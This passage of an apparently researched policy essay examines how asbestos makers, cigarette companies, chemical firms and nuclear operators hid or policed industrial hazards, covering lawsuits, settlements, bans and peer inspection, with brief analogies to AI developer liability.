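American manufacturers kept quiet about asbestosis. In October 1935, Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Vandiver Brown about a trade magazine that wanted to cover the disease. Brown was a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest American producer. Simpson thought that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better, and Brown agreed that asbestosis should get as little publicity as possible.

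The economist Michelle White, in *Asbestos and the Future of Mass Torts*, adds that the major producers commissioned research in the 1930s that showed the danger, and kept the results secret. Johns-Manville gave its workers medical examinations but, to hold down compensation claims, did not tell them if they had asbestosis. Safer substitutes already existed for many uses. Executives worried about what outsiders might find out, and rival firms helped each other keep the secret. This conduct is better explained by firms hiding the danger to protect their profits than by competition forcing them to keep selling asbestos.

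A 1945 survey of Navy shipyards was a poor test of the danger to insulation workers, because 95 per cent of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, too short a time for asbestosis to show. It found only three cases among them, and its report described the work as relatively safe, which seemed to support the manufacturers. In 1965 the New York physician Irving Selikoff and his colleagues reported on 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union. Nearly half of the men they examined had signs of asbestosis, as did more than 90 per cent of those with over forty years' experience. In another study, of 370 workers who had belonged to the union in 1942, 113 died between 1963 and 1968, compared with an expected 60.

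### Workers' compensation and the Borel case

Employees of asbestos manufacturers could rarely sue their employers. State workers' compensation programmes paid people who fell ill because of their jobs, but in return barred them from suing. The manufacturers supported these programmes and lobbied for low payments and strict eligibility rules. Many workers left their jobs before they knew they were ill, or missed the deadline for a claim. In 1969 Johns-Manville paid nearly $1 million to 285 employees with severe asbestosis, or about $3,500 each. Such small payments gave the company little reason to control asbestos dust.

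The bar did not protect manufacturers from lawsuits by people who used their products while working for someone else. Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. He testified that he blew dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls" and knew the dust was bad for him, but that his fellow workers believed it dissolved in the lungs. He sued eleven manufacturers in October 1969 and died before the trial. The jury put the damages at $79,436.

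The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states, upheld the verdict in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). It held that a manufacturer must know what an expert in its field would know, test its products, and warn users of dangers it could foresee. Nobody could tell whose dust had made Borel ill, so the court made each remaining defendant liable for the whole unpaid sum. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 1974, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Hardy v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation*.

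The manufacturers lost because they had not given adequate warnings. The Fifth Circuit accepted that asbestos insulation might be useful enough to justify its sale if workers could decide for themselves whether to take the risk. In principle, a manufacturer could have kept selling asbestos with an honest label, but the label would probably have driven away customers, and it could not have helped people who had already breathed the dust.

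### Who paid, and how much

Lawyers filed 25,000 more suits over the next decade. They found evidence that the manufacturers had known of the danger for decades, and juries often added punitive damages, which insurance often does not cover. Many companies began to settle rather than risk a trial. Settlements made claims cheaper to pursue, so law firms screened workers in large numbers and sued on behalf of many whose X-rays showed scarring but who had no disability.

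RAND, an American research institute, estimated in 2005 that about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002, against at least 8,400 defendants. The defendants and their insurers had spent about $70 billion, and less than half of it reached the claimants.

| Where the money went | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants' and insurers' legal costs | $21 billion | 31 per cent |
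| Claimants' legal costs | $19 billion | 27 per cent |
| Claimants, after legal costs | $30 billion | 42 per cent |

Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It could still pay its debts, but it expected enormous future claims. Under a plan that a court approved in 1988, the company put assets worth more than $3 billion, including 80 per cent of its stock, into a trust for victims, who could claim from the trust but could no longer sue the company. The trust ran short of money within two years, and a judge halted most payments. In 1995 the trust resumed paying at 10 per cent of each claim's agreed value, and in 2001 it cut the rate to 5 per cent.

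By mid-2004 at least 73 asbestos defendants had gone bankrupt, about half of them since the start of 2000. The American Academy of Actuaries (2006) reported that bankruptcies then slowed, and that claims for less severe conditions fell in 2004 and 2005.

### Why the threat of damages was weak

Suppose that a year's asbestos sales in 1950 earned a firm $10 million and would cause $100 million of illness in 1980. The firm could set aside a smaller sum in 1950 and invest it until the claims arrived. At a return of 8 per cent a year, each dollar would grow to about $10 in thirty years:

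$100 million ÷ 1.08³⁰ ≈ $9.9 million

The firm would come out slightly ahead by selling asbestos even if it were certain to pay every victim in full.

The firm might not be able to pay its victims in full. Suppose that by 1980 it had $20 million of its own and $20 million of insurance. Victims could collect at most $40 million, and the owners would lose only $20 million.

| Payment in 1980 | Value in 1950 at 8 per cent | Value in 1950 at 3 per cent |
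|---|---|---|
| $100 million, the full damages | $9.9 million | $41.2 million |
| $40 million, all that victims can collect | $4.0 million | $16.5 million |
| $20 million, the owners' share | $2.0 million | $8.2 million |

At an interest rate of 3 per cent instead of 8, the full damages would easily exceed the $10 million profit. But the owners' share would not exceed it at either rate, because the firm could not pay for most of the harm. If victims had only an even chance of proving their claims, the owners' expected loss at 8 per cent would fall to $1 million.

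Some firms tried to put their assets out of victims' reach. Raymark, the successor to Simpson's company, created a firm called Raytech in 1986. Through a series of transactions, Raytech acquired Raymark's only two profitable divisions but none of its asbestos liability. Courts held Raytech responsible anyway, but it took them until 1998 to settle that its liability was unlimited.

Insurers can preserve deterrence by charging more for dangerous products, but only if they know about the danger, and the asbestos manufacturers had hidden it. White reports that two insurers paid about $1 billion each because of small policies they had sold many years earlier to a distributor of asbestos insulation.

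As the main manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers pursued companies with weaker connections to asbestos. The baby-food maker Gerber, for example, became a defendant because it owned factories that contained asbestos. RAND warned that executives have little reason to be careful if they think their own conduct hardly affects what their firms will pay. The bankruptcies also eliminated an estimated 52,000 to 60,000 jobs, according to a study by Joseph Stiglitz and colleagues that RAND cites. Most of the executives who chose to stay silent in 1935 had probably retired or died by the time Johns-Manville went bankrupt.

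A tax of just over $10 million in 1950 would have made the sales in this example unprofitable immediately. The American states' later settlement with cigarette makers fell between a tax and a lawsuit, since it charged the companies every year while they kept selling. Delays in paying damages, and firms that can't pay them, also matter for proposals to make AI developers liable for the harm they cause.

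### How much of the fall liability explains

In the table below, the figures for 1932, 1951 and 1994 come from White and the others from Flanagan.

| Year | American asbestos use, in tonnes | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 100,000 | Britain has begun regulation, and some safer substitutes are known |
| 1951 | 700,000 | industrial hygienists have recommended a dust limit (1947) |
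| 1973 | 803,000 | the first federal workplace limits are new, and the Fifth Circuit decides *Borel* |
| 1994 | 25,000 | Johns-Manville has been through bankruptcy, and a federal ban has failed in court |
| 2025 | 50 | a second federal ban is taking effect |

Asbestos use rose eightfold after some substitutes became available, so substitutes alone were not enough to drive it out. But they made it easier for firms to switch once asbestos became a legal risk.

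The lawsuits probably did not start the decline in asbestos use. Use fell quickly after 1973, when few people had yet sued but the federal government had already drawn attention to the danger. Myers (1974), presenting a paper for the asbestos producer Union Carbide at a conference of plastics engineers, complained about press coverage since two agencies had classed asbestos as a hazard. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had by then set a workplace limit of 5 fibres per cubic centimetre of air, to be lowered later to 2. Even the lower limit was weak, since a worker could still breathe in about 10 million fibres in an eight-hour day.

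Liability better explains why asbestos use kept falling until almost none was left. White points out that consumption fell more slowly in Europe, where few victims received compensation. In the mid-1980s about 500 people a year developed mesothelioma in France, but only 20 to 40 received payments. Europe differed from the United States in other ways too, so the comparison can't show exactly how much of the decline liability caused. But American workplace limits were weak and no general ban was in force, so the near-total decline is hard to explain without the lawsuits.

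The threat of damages was stronger by then because the thirty-year delay had already passed for earlier victims. Firms could see what exposure in the 1940s was costing, and could expect similar claims from anyone they were still exposing. Suits also spread to companies that merely used asbestos, which was often unfair to them but probably persuaded customers to stop buying it.

### Two federal bans

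In 1989 the EPA banned most asbestos products. The Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban in 1991, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to control the risk. The ban survived for a few products and for new uses of asbestos. The EPA did not appeal to the Supreme Court, and Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016.

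By 2015 chlorine makers were the only American firms still using raw asbestos, which they use in diaphragms that separate the chemicals they produce. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still on the American market. Imports of the raw fibre had to stop that May. Most of the remaining chlorine plants that use asbestos must replace it by 2029 and the rest by 2036, while gaskets for work on nuclear waste may stay in use until the end of 2037. A 2019 rule stops firms from reviving abandoned uses before the EPA has assessed them (USGS, *Asbestos*, 2025).

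Chemical trade associations challenged the 2024 ban as too strict, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups challenged it as too weak. The Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges on 19 November 2026 in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). None of the groups had properly shown that the rule injured its members, which the court needed before it could hear the case. The lawyer Jon Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that Olin, a chemical company that the ban directly regulated, had withdrawn its own challenge in May.

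The ban therefore remains in force, but the court did not decide whether the EPA had issued it lawfully. Another panel of the same court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule.

### Asbestos in the rest of the world

The world's mines produced about 960,000 tonnes of asbestos in 2025, more than the United States used in its peak year. Russia mined 310,000 tonnes, China and Kazakhstan about 250,000 each, and Brazil 150,000. Most asbestos now goes into cement pipes, roofing sheets and other building materials in Asia. World consumption has fallen by more than half since 2000, but Flanagan expects demand to continue for the foreseeable future. Brazil's supreme court ruled in 2017 that mining asbestos was unconstitutional and upheld the ruling in 2023, but the country's only producer was still mining it in 2025.

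## How the cigarette makers' joint denial broke down

Lawsuits helped drive asbestos almost entirely out of American products, but cigarettes are still on sale in every state. The big cigarette companies did end a deception. From 1954 until the late 1990s, they jointly denied that anyone had proved smoking harmful, although their own scientists had concluded that it was. They also gave up some marketing, including billboards and cartoon characters.

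### The meeting at the Plaza Hotel

In 1950 British and American researchers separately reported that people with lung cancer were far more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. Three years later an American team produced tumours on mice by painting cigarette tar on their skin. On 15 December 1953 the heads of five of the six major companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, fearing for the industry's survival, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. The sixth company, Liggett, stayed away but later joined the others.

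The cigarette makers hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton and, on 4 January 1954, published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". The full-page advertisement ran in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers, according to *TIRC Announced*, which reprints it. In it, the companies said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to support research.

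The companies also created a joint research committee, which Hill & Knowlton ran from one floor below its own offices, as Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* describes. The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research. It paid for "special projects" meant to produce favourable results and witnesses for lawsuits, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009).

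In private, company scientists were much less doubtful. The Justice Department's *Proof Brief for the United States of America*, filed in 2007 to defend a judgment against the companies, quotes many of their internal documents. In 1962 scientists at R.J. Reynolds called the evidence against cigarette smoke "overwhelming". Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1960s paper, from late in the decade, that "doubt is our product". Yet as late as 1997 the head of Philip Morris's parent company said he would probably shut the business at once if someone showed that smoking caused lung cancer. Ethyl had made a similar promise about leaded petrol, and DuPont about CFCs.

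Hill & Knowlton's planning memorandum also recorded an understanding that no company would "seek a competitive advantage" by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than others. Without that understanding, a company might have won customers by admitting the danger and offering a safer cigarette. The denial therefore looks like collusion to protect profits that depended on hiding the danger. There is less evidence that the companies colluded over the product itself. After a nine-month trial, the federal judge Gladys Kessler concluded in 2006 that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

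### Competition on health claims

Some economists think competition was informing smokers until the government stopped it. Calfee (1985) made this case in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* while working at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising. A small company that frightened smokers lost little if some of them quit, because most had been buying its rivals' brands. It could also win over many of those who kept smoking by presenting its own brand as safer.

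In the early 1950s Lorillard promised "real health protection" from the filter on its Kent cigarettes, and Philip Morris said its brand "takes the fear out of smoking". The two largest companies, which had 59 per cent of the market, avoided such advertising. Sales per person fell by 2.8 per cent in 1953 and 6.1 per cent in 1954. Calfee argues that the advertisements made the fall steeper than the medical news alone would have.

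In September 1954 the FTC told the companies to stop making health claims that they could not support scientifically, and it published formal rules a year later. Calfee gives these rules much of the credit for ending the frightening advertisements. But the trade press had noticed a sharp decline in such advertising in the summer of 1954, before the FTC acted and only months after the Plaza meeting. The companies' understanding among themselves, or alarm at their falling sales, probably caused much of the decline.

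The understanding did not last long. From 1957 several companies competed to advertise the lowest tar, the residue in smoke that contains many of its cancer-causing chemicals. During this "tar derby", average nicotine per cigarette fell roughly in line with tar, from 3.01 milligrams in 1955 to 1.82 in 1959. At the end of 1959 the FTC demanded proof that less tar meant better health. Gathering it would have taken many years, so in February 1960 the companies agreed to drop tar claims. The FTC reversed its policy in 1966. Calfee calculates that nicotine fell more during the derby than over the next fifteen years.

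His history shows that companies will abandon a shared position on health when doing so is profitable, and that a regulator's demand for proof can suppress a useful warning. But it doesn't show that smokers ended up well informed. C. Lee Peeler, in a history of the FTC's policy, points out that the companies had no standard test for their tar figures. The National Cancer Institute (2001) reports that spending on cigarette advertising nearly tripled between 1952 and 1959, largely to persuade smokers to switch to filtered brands they presumed were safer. Sales per person rose again during the tar derby.

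The low-tar brands also helped smokers less than their tar figures implied. Smokers who wanted more nicotine puffed more often, inhaled more deeply or covered the filter's air holes with their fingers, and so took in more tar. Evidence at Kessler's trial showed that the companies understood this by the early 1970s but kept promoting low-tar cigarettes to worried smokers.

### Why a broadcast ban suited the companies

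In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertising must also give free airtime to anti-smoking messages. Calfee reports that sales per person fell by 6.8 per cent over 1968 and 1969, though taxes and prices were rising too. In July 1969 the companies offered to withdraw their broadcast advertising together and asked Congress for an antitrust exemption to do so. Congress instead banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 2 January 1971.

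Most of the free anti-smoking messages disappeared along with the advertisements, and cigarette sales began to rise again. The companies' spending on advertising and promotion fell by about 30 per cent in 1971. They lost few sales by stopping together, because much of their advertising had only moved smokers from one brand to another. New brands lost the quickest way to become known. The economists Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin reported in 1988 that the companies' share prices had risen in response to the ban.

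### Forty years of failed lawsuits

Smokers began suing in 1954. Over the next forty years they brought more than 800 cases and collected no damages. The companies refused to settle, and spent so much defending each case that many plaintiffs' lawyers gave up. Juries tended to blame the smoker. In court the companies argued that everybody knew smoking might be dangerous, while in public they denied that anyone had proved it. The warnings that Congress required on packets from 1966 strengthened the courtroom argument, whereas insulation workers had won against the asbestos makers partly because nobody had warned them.

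In 1988 a New Jersey jury ordered Liggett to pay $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer. An appeals court overturned the award, and the family dropped the case in 1992. But the Supreme Court had ruled that year that the federal law requiring warning labels on cigarettes did not protect companies against claims that they had lied or conspired to hide the facts. To win such claims, plaintiffs needed evidence of deceit, most of which the companies held.

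### Merrell Williams and Jeffrey Wigand

Merrell Williams was a paralegal at a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, that represented Brown & Williamson. From 1988 he sorted the company's old papers, and he secretly copied about 4,000 pages. In 1994 he gave them to Richard Scruggs, a lawyer who was preparing a suit for the state of Mississippi. Copies soon reached Congress, journalists and a researcher at the University of California, which put them on the internet in 1995. In a 1963 memo, the company's chief lawyer had written that Brown & Williamson was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Weeks before the papers became public, the heads of seven tobacco companies had sworn to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

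Brown & Williamson accused Williams of theft and obtained court orders against him, but could not recover all the copies. The private suits had revealed some internal documents, but never such a full record of one company's internal views. Mississippi sued the industry in May 1994, and other states followed, seeking to recover what they had spent on treating poor smokers. The usual defence, that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke, was much weaker against a state.

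The papers were mostly decades old, so the states also needed a witness who could describe recent conduct under oath. Jeffrey Wigand headed research at Brown & Williamson from 1989 until the company fired him in 1993. In November 1995 he testified in Mississippi's case that the company's former chief executive had lied to Congress about nicotine, and that its lawyers had edited the minutes of a scientific meeting to remove damaging passages.

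Wigand had signed a confidentiality agreement, an obstacle some people leaving AI companies also faced later. CBS held back an interview with him for about three months because its lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson would sue the network. The company sued Wigand and gave reporters a dossier attacking his character, but the *Wall Street Journal* found little support for many of the allegations. Even so, he could speak with authority about only one company, which called him a disgruntled former employee.

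### Liggett's defection and the Minnesota documents

Liggett was the smallest of the major companies, with about 2 per cent of the market. In March 1996 it settled with five states and with lawyers for a proposed nationwide group of smokers. A year later it settled with 22 states and admitted that smoking causes cancer, that nicotine is addictive and that the industry had marketed cigarettes to minors. It promised the states a quarter of its pretax profits for 25 years, agreed to help them against its rivals, and handed over notes of the companies' joint legal meetings.

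Liggett had commercial reasons for this. One large verdict could have bankrupted the company. Its owner, Bennett LeBow, was also trying to gain control of the much larger RJR Nabisco, and the 1996 settlement offered terms that could have covered a merged company. As in the 1950s, a small company had less to lose if smoking declined. After Liggett's admission, the other companies could no longer claim that the whole industry doubted smoking's harms. The notes also covered the companies' joint planning, which an insider from one company could not fully describe. The other companies went to court to keep them secret.

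Minnesota had sued in August 1994, and it used the lawsuit to make companies across the industry produce about 35 million pages from their files. The judge ordered them to hand over thousands of documents they had withheld as confidential legal advice, because he found evidence that the lawyers' work had furthered a fraud. The state had obtained these papers through the court, so the companies could not claim they were stolen. In May 1998, as the trial was ending, the companies settled for more than $6 billion and agreed to keep the documents open to the public.

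### The settlement of 1998 and the judgment of 2006

In June 1997 the companies sought a broad settlement, offering the states $368.5 billion over 25 years in return for a federal law limiting future lawsuits. The resulting bill failed in the Senate a year later. On 23 November 1998 the four largest companies signed a narrower Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. The other four states had settled separately. The companies expected to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years, and the payments continue indefinitely.

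In the settlement, the companies gave up billboards, cartoon characters and branded merchandise, and agreed to close the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute, which had been their main public representative. Disclosures had embarrassed the companies, but the settlement bound most of the industry to the same enforceable terms. It also made denial less useful, since the companies were already paying the states. Each company's payments depend on how many cigarettes it sells, so they work much like a tax. The largest companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately, which passed much of the cost on to people who kept smoking. In October 1999, Philip Morris acknowledged on its website an overwhelming medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer.

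The 1998 settlement contained no admission of wrongdoing. The federal government sued the companies in September 1999 under an anti-racketeering law. Philip Morris had to pay $2.75 million during the case because eleven executives had violated an order to preserve documents, according to the Justice Department's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. In August 2006, Judge Kessler issued 4,088 findings of fact and ruled that the companies had run an illegal enterprise to deceive the public. No earlier step had produced a court judgment on the joint conduct as a whole. She excused Liggett from her orders because it had withdrawn from the conspiracy. She found that the other companies were still making misleading statements, that parts of the settlement were expiring, and that the states could not fully enforce it.

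Kessler banned descriptions such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. She could not confiscate their past profits, because an appeals court had ruled in 2005 that the law did not allow it. She regretted this limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She also refused the government's request for $14 billion in other remedies. CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* quotes an analyst who considered the decision a complete win for the companies "from a business perspective". The appeals court upheld most of her judgment in 2009, but the companies kept contesting the wording of the corrections, and the first did not appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017.

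### Why fewer Americans smoke

Federal surveys show how far smoking has fallen among American adults.

| Year | Adults who smoke cigarettes |
|---|---|
| 1965 | 42.4 per cent |
| 1980 | 33.2 per cent |
| 1990 | 25.5 per cent |
| 1998 | 24.1 per cent |
| 2010 | 19.3 per cent |
| 2020 | 12.5 per cent |
| 2025 | 9 per cent |

ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026) reports the latest figure, which is preliminary. *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low* (Brenan, 2026) reports that Gallup, which asks a different question, put the rate at 11 per cent in August 2026.

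Most of the fall in smoking before 1998 came while the companies were still denying the harm, so the end of the denial cannot explain it. The smoking rate fell by about 0.55 percentage points a year both before and after the 1998 settlement, but as a proportion of remaining smokers, the decline was about twice as fast afterward. The decline had almost stopped between 1990 and 1998. This is consistent with the settlement having helped, but taxes, smoke-free laws and addiction treatments spread in the same years. More recently, e-cigarettes, which about 7 per cent of adults now use, have probably drawn some people away from smoking.

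Price has the clearest effect on cigarette sales. Calfee cites studies suggesting that a 10 per cent price rise cuts sales by about 5 per cent. When Congress doubled the federal tax in 1983, prices rose by about 8 per cent, which should have cut sales per person by 4 per cent. Sales per person fell by 7.6 per cent, so something else also reduced them. The 45-cent increase of 1998 raised the price of a pack by about a fifth, which should have cut sales by about a tenth. Sales fell by between 6 and 10 per cent in 1999, depending on the count. The settlement therefore reduced smoking at least partly by making cigarettes more expensive.

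It also paid for "truth", a national advertising campaign aimed at teenagers. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the campaign accounted for about 22 per cent of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002.

Smoke-free rules also reduced smoking. In a 2002 review of 26 workplace studies, Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz found that a complete ban cut the share of employees who smoked by 3.8 percentage points. Some employers may have adopted bans because their staff were already quitting, which would exaggerate the estimated effect. In a 2016 computer simulation of the decline in smoking since 1965, David Levy and colleagues attributed the largest share to price increases. But their model took its estimates of each policy's effect from earlier studies, so it shares any errors in them.

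### New cigarette companies

A company that had not signed the 1998 settlement owed nothing under it and could undercut those that had. The settlement therefore encouraged states to pass laws making outsiders pay about as much per cigarette as signers did into escrow, a locked account that would cover future judgments against them. A state that did not enforce such a law risked losing some of its settlement money. Small companies that signed within 90 days owed money only on sales above roughly their previous level.

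Critics, including lawyers at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the result a government-backed cartel, because the big companies raised prices together and the states penalised anyone who undercut them. In 2004 a federal appeals court allowed cigarette importers to pursue an antitrust claim, but New York State eventually won the case.

Defenders reply that cheap cigarettes from a new company are as deadly as any others, and would have undone the effect of the price increase. A new company could also have sold cigarettes for years and closed before its customers fell ill, leaving them unable to collect damages. The rules did not keep newcomers out altogether, since companies outside the settlement increased their share of the market from less than 1 per cent in 1997 to several per cent by 2003. These are good reasons to charge every company for each cigarette it sells, but they do not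 justify the exemption for small companies that signed early, which gave those companies an advantage over later entrants and a reason not to grow.

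## Self-policing by chemical makers and nuclear operators

Unlike the cigarette companies, which set up joint bodies to deny that their products were harmful, American chemical makers and nuclear operators set up theirs to make their plants safer, after disasters turned the public against their whole industries. The chemical makers and nuclear operators each wrote their own standard, but only the nuclear operators backed theirs with penalties, and it seems to have worked better.

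### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical makers started a safety programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in October 1989. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. They add that people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived near a plant, so a careful firm could do little to protect its own reputation.

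The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership for its roughly 180 firms. They accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than a hundred management practices. The codes specified the procedures firms needed, but not how much pollution they had to cut. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a firm could in theory comply with a trivial reduction, such as using less office paper.

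Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. By 2000 the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The weak enforcement was partly due to competition law, which often restricts how competitors can penalize one another.

### Why heavy polluters joined

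King and Lenox studied data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They used the reports on toxic emissions that plants must file with the EPA, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type.

Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme. Economists call this adverse selection. A group that cannot check its members attracts firms that want its good reputation without earning it.

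Suppose the programme's good name is worth 4 to a dirty firm, which regulators and campaigners are watching, and 2 to a clean one. Following the codes would cost the dirty firm 6 and the clean firm 1. If nobody checks, the dirty firm joins, changes nothing and gains 4. If inspectors expel firms that don't comply, the dirty firm would have to spend 6 to gain 4, so it stays out and keeps polluting. It will join and comply only if staying out costs it more than 2.

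Firms may also relax once they have joined, because membership shields them from criticism. This is a separate problem, which economists call moral hazard.

The good name did have value. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to the others after a major crisis in the industry, and that this effect shrank after the industry began policing itself. In the years King and Lenox studied, they found no sign that clean firms were leaving to avoid being associated with dirty ones.

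### Did members pollute less or have fewer accidents?

The chemical industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied, but after 1990 firms outside the programme sped up their yearly cuts by about 11 percentage points, and members by less than 2. Members also improved more slowly than similar non-members.

That second result is fragile. When King and Lenox looked only at how firms changed after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few firms had joined or left, so this test was weak. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The study found no sign that Responsible Care sped up firms' improvement, but it does not prove that the programme slowed it.

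Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the programme's effect from the kind of firm that joined it. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If Dow faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join, and its membership then covers its plant in Louisiana as well. The New Jersey pressure should affect the Louisiana plant's pollution only through Dow's membership.

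A study of 3,278 plants, using data from 1988 to 2001, estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so this increase would have offset nearly four years of progress. The size of the increase is uncertain because an earlier version of the study, with fewer plants, found no effect on average, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

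The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. They counted only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

The estimate is probably too high. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, while non-members had 1.12. If the 69 per cent figure were right, members would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the non-members' rate. The result was also statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a lenient standard. When the economists instead matched members with similar non-members, they found that members had 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants, which is more believable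 and still a useful gain.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a good reason why accidents and pollution might differ. Managers can prevent some accidents just by being more careful, which saves the firm money on insurance and legal claims. Cutting emissions often takes expensive new equipment, and the law did not limit several of the chemicals the researchers counted, so a firm might gain nothing by cutting them. A code without penalties seems to have helped only where firms benefited from following it anyway.

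### What outside certification changed

In response to the criticism, the association said that a modern management system had replaced the codes and that a new security programme required outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member needed certification from an outside auditor.

King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox helped bring about these changes and that later results were encouraging. Members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), which tested certification itself at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third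 party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found that certification had no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, so a firm could have the right procedures, pass an honest audit and still emit as much as before.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

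In March 1979 one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter federal rules. That December the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about twenty people. A third of each team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks reviewing a plant's records and two weeks at the plant, watching operators handle simulated emergencies. The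 visitors knew the work well and took useful ideas home.

INPO graded every site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough to shut the plant. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, between 10 and 15 per cent got a 3 or a 4, and none had got a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president met the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At dinner INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

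Good grades also lowered what utilities paid to insure their plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they owned jointly. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have lost its cover. None had left. Responsible Care had no such penalty for companies that stayed out.

INPO kept its grades from the public, but it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, when it found serious problems at a plant. The NRC could then send its own inspectors and order the plant to close.

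INPO has since changed its methods, as it explains in its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). It still grades plants from 1 to 5, but since 2021 it has alternated large reviews with smaller visits, and it sends bigger teams to weaker plants. The insurer, which in 2011 could only look at the grades in INPO's office, now gets copies of the inspection reports.

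### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. Some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO arranged more inspections and wrote to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, but was not satisfied with its response. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Philadelphia Electric drew up a restart plan, which a panel of industry figures convened by INPO sharply condemned. In 1988 several of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

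The Deepwater Horizon commission saw this as the moment when INPO earned its authority. It is also evidence of how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO had complained for more than two years before the shutdown, but the executives lost their jobs only when the plant was idle and needed the NRC's permission to restart.

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, neither INPO nor the NRC acted in time. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick held in the cooling water, which is under very high pressure when the reactor runs. The acid had been leaking for years, through several rounds of INPO inspections. In late 2001 NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut for checks by the end of December, because parts had cracked in similar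 reactors, but the agency let the owner, FirstEnergy, keep it running until mid-February.

INPO later began special visits to look for this kind of corrosion. Peer inspectors know what to look for, but they may share their hosts' idea of what is normal.

### Fewer emergency shutdowns

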